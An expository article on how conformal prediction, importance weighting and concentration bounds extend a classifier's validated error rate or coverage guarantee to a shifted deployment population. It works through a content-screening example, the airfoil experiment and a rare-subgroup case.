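# Bounding a classifier's error rate when deployment data differ from validation data

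## From a validated error rate to an error rate in deployment

A classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to each input, such as "tumour" or "no tumour" to a scan, or "harmful" or "acceptable" to a message. Its error rate on a population is the probability that it mislabels an input drawn from that population. Developers estimate this rate by validation, which means running the classifier on inputs with known labels and counting the mistakes. In deployment, the inputs often come from a population with a different make-up, so the validated error rate may no longer hold. Statisticians call this change of population "distribution shift". Several families of methods can extend an error bound from the validation population to the deployment population, but all of them need some knowledge of the shift or some assumption about it.

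P is the source distribution, the population that supplied the labeled validation data. Q is the target distribution, the population on which people use the classifier.

### What a validation set measures

Hsu (2023), in *Some uses of the binomial distribution*, defines the error rate of a classifier f with respect to a distribution P, as the probability that f(X) ≠ Y when the pair (X, Y) is drawn from P. If the true rate is θ and the m validation examples are independent draws from P, the number of mistakes follows a binomial distribution with mean mθ, and the observed rate has a standard deviation of √(θ(1−θ)/m). For an error rate of 1% and 10,000 examples, the standard deviation is about 0.1 percentage points.

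Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, argued that researchers should report classification results with a test set bound. This is the highest error rate at which the probability of seeing so few mistakes is at least some small δ. With 100 mistakes in 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, the bound is about 1.18%. It holds for any classifier and any P, provided that the developers fixed the classifier before they used the validation set and drew the examples independently from P.

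The following invented example, which later sections reuse, shows how a classifier's error rate can rise in deployment. A text-screening classifier labels messages as harmful or acceptable. It errs on 0.5% of plainly worded messages and on 5.5% of indirectly worded ones, which rely on hints and euphemism. The source population is 90% plain and 10% indirect, so the overall error rate is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%. The target population is 60% plain and 40% indirect, so the rate there is 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 5.5% = 2.5%. This is fifteen standard deviations above the validated rate and more than twice the test set bound, although the developers validated correctly and nobody changed the classifier. A larger sample from P would only narrow the interval around 1%.

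The test set bound gives an upper limit on the error of a fixed classifier. Often, though, the operator can adjust a setting, such as the probability above which a message counts as harmful, and wants to choose it so that the error stays below a target. Methods for distribution shift exist for both tasks.

### Split conformal prediction

The best-known method for meeting a target is conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels in place of a single one and controls how often the set misses the truth. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace it to work by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik in 1998, and its most common variant, split conformal prediction, to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and co-authors. The probability that the set contains the true label is its coverage; one minus that is its miscoverage, and α is the miscoverage the operator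 will tolerate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a recipe that amounts to this:

1. Take a trained classifier and n labeled calibration examples that it did not see in training.
2. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is high when label y fits input x badly according to the model. One minus the probability that the classifier gives to y will do.
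3. Score every calibration example with its true label, sort the scores, and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up.
4. For a new input, output every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 500 calibration examples and α = 10%, k is 451, one more than the 450 that a plain 90% quantile would give. Suppose the 451st score is 0.8. If the classifier gives a message probabilities of 0.95 for harmful and 0.05 for acceptable, the prediction set is {harmful}, because the acceptable label scores 0.95, which is above 0.8. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, both labels score below 0.8 and are included in the set, and the operator might send the message to a human reviewer.

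The guarantee assumes that the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one population have this property, and so do random draws without replacement from a finite pool. The n+1 scores are then exchangeable too, because the score function does not depend on any of these examples. Leaving ties aside, the new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n+1. The set covers the true label exactly when that rank is k or lower, which has probability k/(n+1), and k was chosen so that this is at least 1−α. In the case above it is 451/501, or 90.02%. The adjustment from n to n+1 counts the new example among the ranks. Without ties, coverage cannot exceed 1−α by more than 1/(n+1). If α is smaller than 1/(n+1), there is no k-th score and the set has to contain every label, so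 a 1% error target requires at least 99 calibration examples.

The argument holds for a classifier of any quality, although a poor one yields large, uninformative sets that still cover at the target rate. But the argument requires the new example to come from the same population as the calibration examples. If indirectly worded messages tend to have high scores, and Q contains four times as many of them as P, then a new score from Q lands in the top ranks more often than one from P would, and coverage falls.

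An extreme case that Angelopoulos and Bates describe for another purpose shows how far coverage can fall. Group A makes up 90% of a population and group B makes up 10%. The prediction sets always contain the true label in group A and never in group B, so coverage is 90%, as intended. If the mix changes to 60% group A and 40% group B, coverage falls to 60%.

A guarantee of 90% coverage at every input would hold for any mix of inputs. If the inputs fall into a few recognizable groups, the operator can calibrate a separate threshold for each group, which requires enough labeled examples in all of them. For continuous inputs, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that any method achieving 90% coverage at every input, for every possible distribution, must include each label at each input with probability at least 90%. This makes it no more informative than returning all labels 90% of the time and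 none otherwise. Methods for distribution shift therefore aim for coverage only under one particular Q or a limited collection of them.

### Guarantees on average and guarantees for one calibration set

The 90.02% above is a marginal guarantee, meaning that it is an average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. The operator has only one calibration set, and the coverage it gives may be higher or lower than the average.

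For independent data, the distribution of coverage across calibration sets is known exactly. Replacing each score with the fraction of the population with a score at or below it turns the n scores into uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. Coverage given the calibration set is then the k-th smallest of these n numbers, which follows a Beta distribution. When (1−α)(n+1) is a whole number, this distribution has mean 1−α and variance α(1−α)/(n+2). At α = 10%, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points for 100 calibration examples and just under 1 point for 1,000. Angelopoulos and Bates put typical coverage with 1,000 examples between 88% and 92%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often a calibration set gives low coverage.

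A calibration-conditional guarantee, also called training-conditional or PAC (probably approximately correct), controls that tail by requiring miscoverage to be at most α for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) credits Vovk with a 2012 result of this kind for split conformal prediction. To obtain the guarantee at a stated α, the operator runs the same procedure at a stricter level, which is about 8.5% for 1,000 calibration examples, α = 10% and δ = 5%. The calculation can also be reversed to find how large the calibration set must be. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to determine which states a system can reach, does this with the inverse of the Beta distribution. The marginal guarantee requires only exchangeability,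 but the calibration-conditional one needs independent draws, because the quantiles of the calibration scores must be close to their population values.

Bounding the error of several fixed classifiers in turn can give the same sort of guarantee. In a procedure that Angelopoulos and Bates present for general error measures, the operator lists candidate thresholds from most cautious to most permissive before seeing the calibration data. The operator then tests, for each threshold in turn, the hypothesis that its error exceeds α, and stops at the first threshold for which the test does not reject that hypothesis. If error only grows as thresholds become more permissive, accepting any threshold with error above α requires wrongly accepting the first such threshold on the list, which happens with probability at most δ. Their simplest test accepts a threshold if its observed error r is below α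 and exp(−2n(α−r)²) is at most δ, where n is the number of calibration examples. With 1,000 examples, α = 10% and δ = 5%, the observed error must be about 6.1% or lower. This is much stricter than the 8.5% above because the test relies on a cruder inequality, and Angelopoulos and Bates recommend sharper tests in practice.

### Kinds of shift

Every guarantee so far concerns the validation distribution P. What we can say about the deployment distribution Q depends on how it differs from P. The joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y factors into the distribution of X and the distribution of Y given X, and shifts are named according to which factor changes.

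Covariate shift changes the distribution of X but not the distribution of Y given X, as when more people write indirectly but any given text still deserves the same label. Conditional shift changes the distribution of Y given X, as when a platform rewrites its rules and a message that was acceptable last month now counts as harmful. Label shift changes the class proportions but not the distribution of X within each class, as when harmful messages become three times as common but read the same as before. Label shift usually changes the distribution of Y given X as well, since an ambiguous text is more likely to be harmful when harmful texts are more common.

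The screening example is a covariate shift with the extra condition that the messages within each kind of wording stay the same. If indirect messages were also better disguised under Q than under P, the 5.5% figure would no longer apply, even if every labeling rule stayed the same.

### The density ratio and the change of measure

The density ratio w(x) is how many times more likely input x is under Q than under P. For plain messages it is 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.667, and for indirect ones 0.4/0.1 = 4.

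The ratio exists only if Q puts no mass where P has none, a condition called absolute continuity. Suppose 5% of target messages used a cipher that never occurred in the source population. Reweighting the source data cannot account for these messages. The classifier might get all of them right or all of them wrong, so the target error is uncertain by five percentage points, and no amount of validation on P can remove that uncertainty.

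Where the condition holds, averages under Q are weighted averages under P. Write p(x) and q(x) for the probabilities of x under the two distributions, and let f be any quantity with a finite average under Q. Then

E_P[w f] = Σ p(x) · (q(x)/p(x)) · f(x) = Σ q(x) · f(x) = E_Q[f].

The sums run over inputs with p(x) > 0, and absolute continuity ensures that this omits no input with positive probability under Q. For continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums. To obtain an error rate, let f be 1 when the classifier errs and 0 otherwise. This f also depends on the label, so strictly the weight should be the ratio of the joint distributions of X and Y. Under covariate shift, the distribution of Y given X is the same in P and Q, so it cancels and leaves w(x). Under label shift, the distribution of X given Y cancels instead, leaving a ratio that depends only on y. For a general shift, nothing cancels,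 and the weight depends on both x and y.

| Wording | Share under P | Share under Q | w | Error rate | Contribution to error under P | Contribution to error under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% | 60% | 0.667 | 0.5% | 0.45 points | 0.30 points |
| Indirect | 10% | 40% | 4 | 5.5% | 0.55 points | 2.20 points |
| All | 100% | 100% | average 1 under P | | 1.00% | 2.50% |

The identity is exact for populations, but estimates from a finite sample are noisy. Of 1,000 validation messages from P, about 100 are indirectly worded, and the classifier errs on five or six of those. After weighting, these five or six errors account for 88% of the estimated target error. Conformal prediction can use the same weights by replacing its ordinary quantile with a weighted one. Both uses require knowing or estimating w.

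### Three measures of how far Q lies from P

When nobody knows w, an operator may still be willing to put a limit on the size of the shift. Three measures of size recur in the literature:

- Total variation is half the sum of |q(x) − p(x)|, which equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event.
- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from P is the average of ln w(x) under Q, in units called nats.
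- The chi-squared divergence of Q from P is the average of (w(x) − 1)² under P, which is the variance of the density ratio.

In the screening example, total variation is (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.30. The KL divergence is 0.6 ln 0.667 + 0.4 ln 4, or about 0.31 nats. Exchanging P and Q changes it to 0.23 nats. Chi-squared is 0.9 × (0.667 − 1)² + 0.1 × (4 − 1)² = 1.0, and nine tenths of it comes from the indirect messages.

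None of these three divergences depends on the classifier. If its two error rates were swapped, so that it erred on 5.5% of plain messages and 0.5% of indirect ones, the divergences would stay the same, but the shift would lower the error from 5% to 3.5%. A limit on the divergence alone cannot distinguish the two cases, so bounds built on such limits have to hold for the worst Q within the stated distance.

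## The airfoil experiment: reweighting with a known density ratio

When an operator knows the density ratio between the source and target populations, conformal prediction can keep its coverage guarantee under covariate shift. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, proved this for a weighted version of the method and tested it on NASA measurements of noise from airfoils (wing sections). Their experiment predicts a number instead of a class, but the method and its proof apply to both.

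### The weighted threshold

Ordinary split conformal prediction gives every calibration score the same influence on the threshold. The weighted version gives each one an influence proportional to its density ratio, and it reserves a share for the new input x as well. Let W = w(X_1) + … + w(X_n) + w(x). The shares are

p_i = w(X_i) / W for calibration example i, and p_new = w(x) / W for the new example.

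The shares add up to 1. The new example's score depends on its unknown label, so the method places the new example's share at infinity. The threshold is the smallest calibration score such that the scores at or below it have a total share of at least 1−α. The rest of the procedure is unchanged. If all the weights are equal, every share is 1/(n+1) and the method reduces to ordinary split conformal prediction.

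In the text-screening example, 1,000 calibration messages would include about 900 plain ones with a weight of 0.667 and 100 indirect ones with a weight of 4, for a total weight of 600 + 400 = 1,000. Suppose 60 of the plain messages and 40 of the indirect ones score above 0.8. These are 10% of the messages, so the unweighted method would set the threshold at about 0.8 for α = 10%. But their weights add up to 60 × 0.667 + 40 × 4 = 200, or 20% of the total, so that threshold would miss the true label for about 20% of target messages. The weighted method raises the threshold until at most 10% of the weight, including the new message's own, is above it.

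Multiplying every weight by the same constant leaves the shares unchanged, so the operator needs to know w only up to a constant factor. In this example, knowing that an indirect message has six times the weight of a plain one is enough. This helps in practice because many formulas for w contain a normalizing constant that is hard to compute, and the usual way of estimating w from unlabeled data also leaves a constant factor undetermined.

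### Why the weighted threshold gives coverage

The proof for ordinary conformal prediction relied on exchangeability. Tibshirani and colleagues generalized this to weighted exchangeability. Random variables have this property if their joint density is a product of one weight function for each variable and a factor that stays the same however the variables are reordered. Under covariate shift, the calibration examples and the new example are weighted exchangeable, and coverage follows in five steps. Each z below is an input x with its label y.

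1. The calibration examples have density p(z). The new example has density w(x)p(z), because labels given inputs follow the same distribution in P and Q. For independent draws, the joint density is therefore w(x_{n+1}) · p(z_1) · … · p(z_{n+1}). Only the factor w(x_{n+1}) depends on which example comes last.
2. Suppose that someone reveals all n+1 examples but not which of them is the new one. There are n! orderings that put z_i last, and each has a density proportional to w(x_i). The probability that z_i is the new example is therefore w(x_i) divided by the sum of all n+1 weights, which is exactly its share.
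3. Given this unordered collection, the new score is a random draw from the n+1 scores, with the shares as probabilities. A draw from any distribution falls at or below the 1−α quantile of that distribution with probability at least 1−α.
4. This quantile uses the new example's true score, which the operator does not have. Moving that score to infinity makes no difference to whether the set covers the true label. If the score lies above the quantile, moving it higher leaves the quantile in place, and the score is still above it. If the score lies at or below the quantile, the move can only raise the quantile, and the score is still at or below it.
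5. Coverage is thus at least 1−α for every unordered collection, and so also on average over all of them.

The proof requires absolute continuity, correct weights and a pure covariate shift. It holds for any classifier, however inaccurate, and places no limit on the size of w. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues gives the same argument for a general shift. Under label shift, the new example's weight depends on its unknown label, so the operator computes a separate threshold for each candidate label.

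The proof gives only a marginal guarantee, but *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that running the weighted method at a stricter level gives a calibration-conditional one. There is also no general limit on how far coverage can exceed 1−α. Without weighting, the excess is at most 1/(n+1), but with weighting, a single example with a very large weight can push the threshold well past the point where coverage reaches 1−α.

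### Inputs with very large weights

If p_new is larger than α, the calibration scores hold less than 1−α of the weight, so no finite threshold is high enough and the prediction set has to contain every label. At α = 10%, this happens when w(x) exceeds one ninth of the total weight of the calibration examples. That total is close to n, since w averages 1 under P.

With 1,000 calibration messages, w(x) would have to exceed about 111 for a new message's share of the total weight to exceed 10%, and the largest weight in the screening example is 4. With only 30 calibration messages, 27 plain and 3 indirect, the calibration weights total 30, and a new indirect message has a share of 4/34, or 11.8%. Its prediction set would be {harmful, acceptable} whatever the classifier's output. A new plain message has a share of only 2.2%, so it could still receive a single label. Indirect messages have a high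 weight because they are much rarer in P than in Q, and three calibration messages are too few to support a 90% guarantee for them.

Infinite prediction sets are common under large shifts. In a simulation in *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Pournaderi, 2026), with 500 calibration points and a chi-squared divergence of about 500, the prediction set was infinite for 38% of test points. Divergences of that size arise easily when inputs have many features. If the features are independent, 1 plus the joint divergence equals the product of 1 plus each feature's divergence, so ten features with a divergence of 1 each have a joint divergence of 2^10 − 1 = 1,023.

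Some of the shifting features may be irrelevant to the label, so Pournaderi proposes computing the weights from a reduced version of the input. In the simulation, reducing the input to one well-chosen dimension cut the fraction of infinite sets from 37.8% to 8.0%, with mean coverage of 92.3% against a target of 90%. But discarding the wrong features can break the covariate shift assumption.

### What happened on the airfoil data

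The airfoil dataset has 1,503 records. The response is a scaled sound pressure level, and the five covariates are log frequency, angle of attack, chord length, air speed and the log of a thickness measured on the suction side. In each of 5,000 trials, Tibshirani and colleagues split the records at random, fitted a linear regression to one quarter, used another quarter (about 376 records) for calibration, and tested on the remaining half. The nonconformity score was the absolute difference between the measured and predicted levels, so each prediction set was an interval around the regression's prediction.

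To create a shift, they resampled the test half with replacement, choosing records with probability proportional to exp(−x_1 + x_5). This exponential tilt favors records with low frequency and large thickness. Lowering x_1 by one unit, or raising x_5 by one, makes a record about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. The tilt equals the density ratio up to a constant. The target coverage was 90%.

| Calibration method | Test records | Mean coverage |
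|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | Not shifted | 90.2% |
| Unweighted | Shifted | 82.2% |
| Weighted with the true ratio | Shifted | 90.8% |
| Weighted with an estimated ratio (logistic regression) | Shifted | 91.0% |
| Weighted with an estimated ratio (random forest) | Shifted | 91.0% |

Without weights, the miss rate rose from 9.8% to 17.8%, because the regression's errors tend to be larger on the records that the tilt makes more common. The true weights restored coverage, and so did weights estimated by training a model to distinguish calibration inputs from shifted ones. But the conditions were favorable, because resampling guaranteed a pure covariate shift, there were only five covariates, and the tilt has exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. The experiment confirms the theorem and shows how much a moderate shift can reduce coverage, but not how often real shifts meet the assumptions.

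Restoring coverage also required longer intervals, because the regression was trained on source records and predicted the shifted records less accurately. Reweighting the scores does not improve those predictions. Random forest weights sometimes produced much longer intervals than logistic regression weights, although mean coverage was the same for both.

### Effective sample size

Coverage varied more from trial to trial with weights than it did for unweighted calibration without a shift. Tibshirani and colleagues attributed this to a smaller effective sample size, for which they used a standard formula:

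n_eff = (Σ w(X_i))² / Σ w(X_i)².

The formula comes from the variance of a weighted average. If n independent values each have variance σ², their weighted average has variance σ² Σw²/(Σw)². This equals σ²/n_eff, the variance of an ordinary average of n_eff values. *Improving the Sensitivity of Gravitational Wave Detection with Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026), which applies the weighted method to a classification task, credits the formula to Kish (1965).

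For the 1,000 calibration messages in the screening example, Σw is 1,000 and Σw² is 900 × 0.444 + 100 × 16 = 2,000, so n_eff is 500. For large samples, n_eff is close to n/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which is 1.0 in this example.

To check the explanation, Tibshirani and colleagues ran unweighted conformal prediction on unshifted test records, using only n_eff randomly chosen calibration records in each trial. The spread of coverage closely matched that of the weighted method on shifted records. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift*, found the same match for a related method that outputs a whole probability distribution. They tested 80% intervals in 1,000 trials on the airfoil data with the same tilt and 1,000 trials on a synthetic dataset.

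### The error rate of a fixed classifier

A developer who wants to know the error rate of a fixed classifier can use the same weights without forming prediction sets. The importance-weighted estimate adds up the weights of the validation examples that the classifier gets wrong and divides by the total weight:

estimated target error = Σ w(X_i) · 1{f(X_i) ≠ Y_i} / Σ w(X_i).

The indicator 1{…} equals 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Suppose the validation set contains 9,000 plain messages with 45 errors and 1,000 indirect messages with 55 errors. The unweighted error rate is 100 in 10,000, or 1%. The weighted errors add up to 45 × 0.667 + 55 × 4 = 250, and the total weight is 10,000, so the estimate is 2.5%. This is the true target error rate, which the developer found without labeling any target messages.

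The effective sample size is 5,000, half the number of validation messages, but the formula overstates the precision here. An estimate from 5,000 labeled messages drawn from Q would have a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points. The weighted estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.30 points, which corresponds to about 2,700 messages from Q. The formula does not account for any connection between weights and errors, and here more than half of the errors occur on the messages with the highest weight. Pournaderi cites a sharper analysis for conformal prediction, in which the effective size can be as low as n divided by the average weight in the top α of the source population, ranked by weight. At α = 10% this average is 4, which gives an effective size of 2,500.

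### Controlling other kinds of loss

Miscoverage treats all mistakes alike, while an operator may care more about one kind. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to any bounded loss that never increases as a setting λ becomes more cautious. Suppose the screening system flags a message whenever the classifier's probability of harm is at least 1−λ, and the loss is 1 for a harmful message that goes unflagged and 0 otherwise. Raising λ can only reduce this loss. For a loss between 0 and 1, the weighted version chooses the smallest λ that satisfies

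(Σ w(X_i) L_i(λ) + w(x)) / (Σ w(X_i) + w(x)) ≤ α,

where L_i(λ) is the loss on calibration example i. The added w(x) in the numerator assumes the worst possible loss on the new example, just as weighted conformal prediction assumes an infinite score.

With 1,000 calibration messages and a target of 1%, the weighted total of misses on the calibration data can be at most 0.01 × 1,004 − 4 = 6.04 when the new message is indirect. One missed indirect message and three missed plain ones would reach that limit. When the new message is plain, the limit is 9.34, which leaves room for two misses of each kind. The limit is therefore stricter for indirect messages, although the guarantee is still an average over both kinds.

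The proof compares the chosen λ with the ideal λ, the one the operator would choose if the new example's loss were known. Assuming the worst loss can only make the chosen λ more cautious, so the actual loss is no higher than it would be at the ideal λ. The ideal λ depends only on the unordered collection of examples, and by step 2 of the earlier proof, its expected loss is the weighted average of the n+1 losses, which is at most α. When the loss is miscoverage, the procedure becomes weighted conformal prediction.

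The method requires a loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. The ordinary error rate can rise, because a more cautious system misses less harm but raises more false alarms. For losses that can rise, Angelopoulos and Bates's group constructed cases in which the expected loss comes arbitrarily close to its maximum. The paper's experiments use random splits of the same data, so they test the method only without a shift, and the support for the weighted version is its proof. In one experiment, on images of gut polyps, the average fraction of polyp pixels missed was 9.87% against a target of 10%.

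The paper also bounds the expected loss when the weights are left out. For losses between 0 and 1, it exceeds α by at most the sum of the total variation distances between each calibration example and the new one. In the screening example each distance is 0.30, so with 1,000 calibration messages the sum is 300 and the bound excludes nothing. For independent data, a simpler argument gives a tighter bound. At any fixed setting, the expected losses under P and Q differ by at most the total variation distance between P and Q, so an expected loss controlled at 10% can rise to at most 40%. The two-group population whose coverage fell from 90% to 60% reaches this limit.

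### When errors within a group become more common

Weights correct for a change in how common each kind of input is. Suppose 40% of target messages are still indirect, but the classifier now errs on 50% of them under Q. The true target error is 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 50% = 20.3%. The weighted estimate is still 2.5%, because its labels come from P, where the classifier errs on only 5.5% of indirect messages. The effective sample size also stays the same.

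A change in the platform's rules could cause such a rise. That would be a conditional shift, which no weights computed from the messages alone can correct. Senders might instead have switched to euphemisms that the classifier handles badly, while the correct label for any given text stayed the same. That would be a covariate shift in the full text, and weights based on the full text could correct for it if those euphemisms also occur in P. The operator's weights can't, because they depend only on whether a message is plain or indirect, and the classifier's error rate among indirect messages has changed.

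Pournaderi calls this second problem leakage. Part of the shift in the discarded features reappears as a change in the distribution of labels or scores given the remaining features. Weighting on the reduced input then guarantees coverage of only 1−α minus the leakage. Unlabeled messages are not enough to measure the leakage, because it involves target labels or scores that depend on them. A small labeled sample from Q would reveal a change as large as the one above. Among 50 indirect messages, an error rate of 5.5% would produce about three mistakes, and a rate of 50% would produce about 25.

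## A subgroup that grows from 0.05% to 1%: how much calibration data a known shift requires

Weighted conformal prediction reaches its target coverage on average over calibration sets, but an operator has only one calibration set. In simulations from Pournaderi's September 2026 preprint, *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, miscoverage exceeded the 5% target for about half of the calibration sets, even with correct weights. A calibration-conditional guarantee, which holds for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets, therefore needs a safety margin, whose size depends on the shift and the amount of calibration data.

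The preprint's running example is a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the source population and about 1% of the target population. In the target population, 99% of inputs come from P and the other 1% come from the subgroup alone. The density ratio is 0.99 + 0.01/0.0005, or about 21, inside the subgroup and 0.99 everywhere else. The ratio bound B, which is an upper limit on the density ratio, is about 21, compared with 4 in the text-screening example. But the chi-squared divergence is only 0.2, compared with 1.0 in the screening example, and the total variation distance is 0.01. The shift is severe and calls for a great deal of calibration data if judged by B, but it is mild by the other two measures.

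The methods below all need the density ratio, or at least a bound on it. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2022) proves that prediction sets with a calibration-conditional guarantee under an unknown covariate shift must include almost any given label with probability at least 1 − (α + δ). With α = δ = 5%, that probability is at least 90%.

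### Multiplying the source error by the largest ratio

The simplest guarantee uses only B. By the change of measure,

Q(error) = E_P[w · 1{error}] ≤ B · E_P[1{error}] = B · P(error).

In the screening example, the source error is 1% and B is 4, so the target error is at most 4%, and its true value is 2.5%. It would reach 4% if the classifier erred on 10% of indirect messages and on no plain ones. With a finite validation set, the operator uses the test set bound in place of the source error and multiplies it by B. That bound was 1.18% for 100 mistakes in 10,000 messages, so the target error is at most 4.7% with 95% confidence. If B also limits the joint density ratio of inputs and labels, the inequality covers conditional shifts too.

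For the subgroup, a source error of 1% gives a limit of 21%. Adding the total variation distance to the source error gives a much lower limit of 2%. In the screening example, adding the distance gives the higher of the two limits, 31%. An operator who knows both numbers can use whichever limit is lower.

### Calibrating at α/B, and rejection sampling

*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gives two ways to turn a known ratio into calibration-conditional guarantees. The cruder way is to ignore the weights and calibrate on source data at the level α/B. If source miscoverage is at most α/B, then target miscoverage is at most α by the inequality above. For α = 5%, the source level is 1.25% in the screening example and 0.24% for the subgroup. Certifying 0.24% with δ = 5% takes at least 1,257 calibration examples, even if the prediction sets miss none of them.

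Their main method is rejection sampling, which turns source data into a smaller sample from the target population. The operator keeps each calibration example with probability w(x)/B and discards the rest. Input x then appears among the kept examples in proportion to p(x) · w(x)/B = q(x)/B. Under covariate shift, this makes the kept examples and their labels independent draws from Q. About m/B of the m examples remain.

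The operator in the screening example starts with 1,000 calibration messages and keeps all 100 indirect ones and about one in six of the 900 plain ones, or 150. These 250 messages are 60% plain and 40% indirect, like the target population, so the operator then calibrates as if there were no shift. With α = δ = 5%, the test set bound allows a threshold at which up to 6 of the 250 true labels fall outside their prediction sets.

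Park and colleagues compared the two methods on DomainNet, a collection of images in 345 classes and six styles. They calibrated on 50,000 images of all styles and tested on one style at a time, with α = 10% and δ = 0.001%. Because they had to estimate the weights, they ran rejection sampling with an interval for each weight and used the worst case within it. On sketches, uncorrected calibration missed 14.2% of true labels. Calibrating at α/B missed 2.0% but returned 142 labels per image on average, while rejection sampling missed 7.8% and returned 40. On infographics, where the classifier's top guess was wrong 71% of the time, calibrating at α/B returned all 345 labels and rejection sampling returned 216.

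Rejection sampling is wasteful when only a few inputs have a high ratio. Among 10,000 calibration examples, about 5 belong to the subgroup. The operator keeps those 5 and about 470 of the other 9,995, discarding 95% of the data to correct for a subgroup that makes up 1% of the target population. The result also depends on which examples the sampling keeps. Pournaderi reran the method 300 times on one fixed set of 5,000 examples from the subgroup case, and coverage ranged from 93.3% to 98.8% against a target of 95%.

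### Reducing under-coverage to a single sum

Pournaderi's alternative keeps every calibration example and adds a margin γ to the weighted threshold. The scores at or below the threshold must now hold at least 1 − α + γ of the calibration weight, and the calculation leaves out the new example's own share. Including that share can only raise the threshold, so the guarantee carries over to the method of Tibshirani and colleagues. For continuous scores, the proof runs as follows:

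1. Let q be the score that exactly a fraction α of target examples exceed. The operator does not know q, but it is a fixed number that does not depend on the calibration data.
2. Suppose that miscoverage exceeds α. Then the threshold lies below q, so the calibration scores below q hold at least 1 − α + γ of the weight.
3. This is the same as saying that U_1 + … + U_m ≥ 0, where U_i = w(X_i) · (1{S_i < q} − (1 − α + γ)) and S_i is the score of calibration example i.
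4. By the change of measure, each U_i has mean (1 − α) − (1 − α + γ) = −γ. Under-coverage therefore requires the average of m independent, bounded terms to exceed its mean by at least γ.

A standard concentration inequality limits the probability of that event. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (Pournaderi and Xiang, 2024) instead controlled the weighted scores at all thresholds at once. Its bound contains a constant of unknown size, so an operator cannot compute a margin from that bound.

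Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the terms, which is B, and gives

P(miscoverage > α) ≤ exp(−2mγ²/B²).

Bernstein's inequality also uses their variance. The variance is small when α is small, because most examples fall below q and contribute little to it. The resulting bound is

P(miscoverage > α) ≤ exp(−mγ² / (2Bα(1−α) + (8/3)Bγ)).

The operator sets the right-hand side equal to δ and solves for the margin γ. If γ is α or more, the required share of the weight is at least 100% and the method returns every label. For α = δ = 5% and B = 4, the margin drops below α at about 9,600 calibration examples with Hoeffding's inequality and at about 1,100 with Bernstein's. At those sizes, the method has only just stopped returning every label. With 10,000 examples, the Hoeffding margin is 4.9 percentage points, so the operator would have to run the method with a target error rate of 0.1%.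 The Bernstein margin is 1.2 points, which allows a target of 3.8%.

### A tail average in place of B

Both formulas treat the subgroup case as if B = 21 described the whole shift. Most of the variance of U_i comes from target examples with scores above q, which the prediction sets miss, and it grows with the density ratio of those examples. They make up 5% of the target population when α = 5%. Using B amounts to assuming that all of them have a ratio of 21, but the subgroup accounts for only 1.05% of the target population. In the worst case, the missed examples are the whole subgroup plus another 3.95% with a ratio of 0.99. Their average ratio is

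T = (1.05 × 21 + 3.95 × 0.99) / 5 ≈ 5.2.

In general, T is the average density ratio over the fraction α of the target population where the ratio is highest. With T in the variance term, the bound becomes

P(miscoverage > α) ≤ exp(−mγ² / (2α²(1+χ²) + 2(1−2α+2γ)αT + (2/3)(αB+γ)γ)).

B remains only in the last term, where it is multiplied by α and γ. In the subgroup case, with 10,000 calibration examples, the margin is 1.2 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for the Bernstein bound based on B alone.

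The table lists the number of calibration examples at which each margin first drops below α, for α = δ = 5%. The preprint gives 9,600 and 1,100, and the other figures follow from its formulas.

| Bound | No shift (B = 1) | Screening example (B = 4) | Subgroup (B = 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 600 | 9,600 | 264,000 |
| Bernstein with B | 270 | 1,100 | 5,700 |
| Bernstein with T | 130 | 500 | 670 |

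With the last bound, the subgroup shift needs only slightly more data than the screening shift, although its B is five times as large. In the screening example, T equals B because indirect messages make up 40% of the target population and therefore all of the worst 5%. The smaller figure there comes from tighter minor terms in the formula.

### A limit on every threshold rule

Some of the margin is unavoidable. Pournaderi proves that for any covariate shift with a bounded ratio, and any rule for choosing one threshold from calibration data, there is a score distribution on which coverage differs from 1 − α by at least

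(1/(4√2)) · √((1 + χ²) α(1−α) / m)

with probability at least 1/4. The rule may use the true density ratio and may involve random choices. The result requires m to be at least B²/(4α(1+χ²)), which is about 1,800 for the subgroup.

The proof compares two hypothetical populations with the same inputs. In the first, scores have the same distribution at every input. In the second, some of the scores at each input x move from below the 1 − α quantile to above it, and the fraction that moves is proportional to w(x). Inputs with high w(x) are rarer in P than in Q, so the change affects a much smaller share of the calibration data than of the target population. If the change is small enough, no method can reliably distinguish the two populations from m calibration examples, yet no single threshold has miscoverage close to α in both. A rule with a calibration-conditional guarantee must therefore set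 its threshold high enough for the second population, and it will often over-cover in the first.

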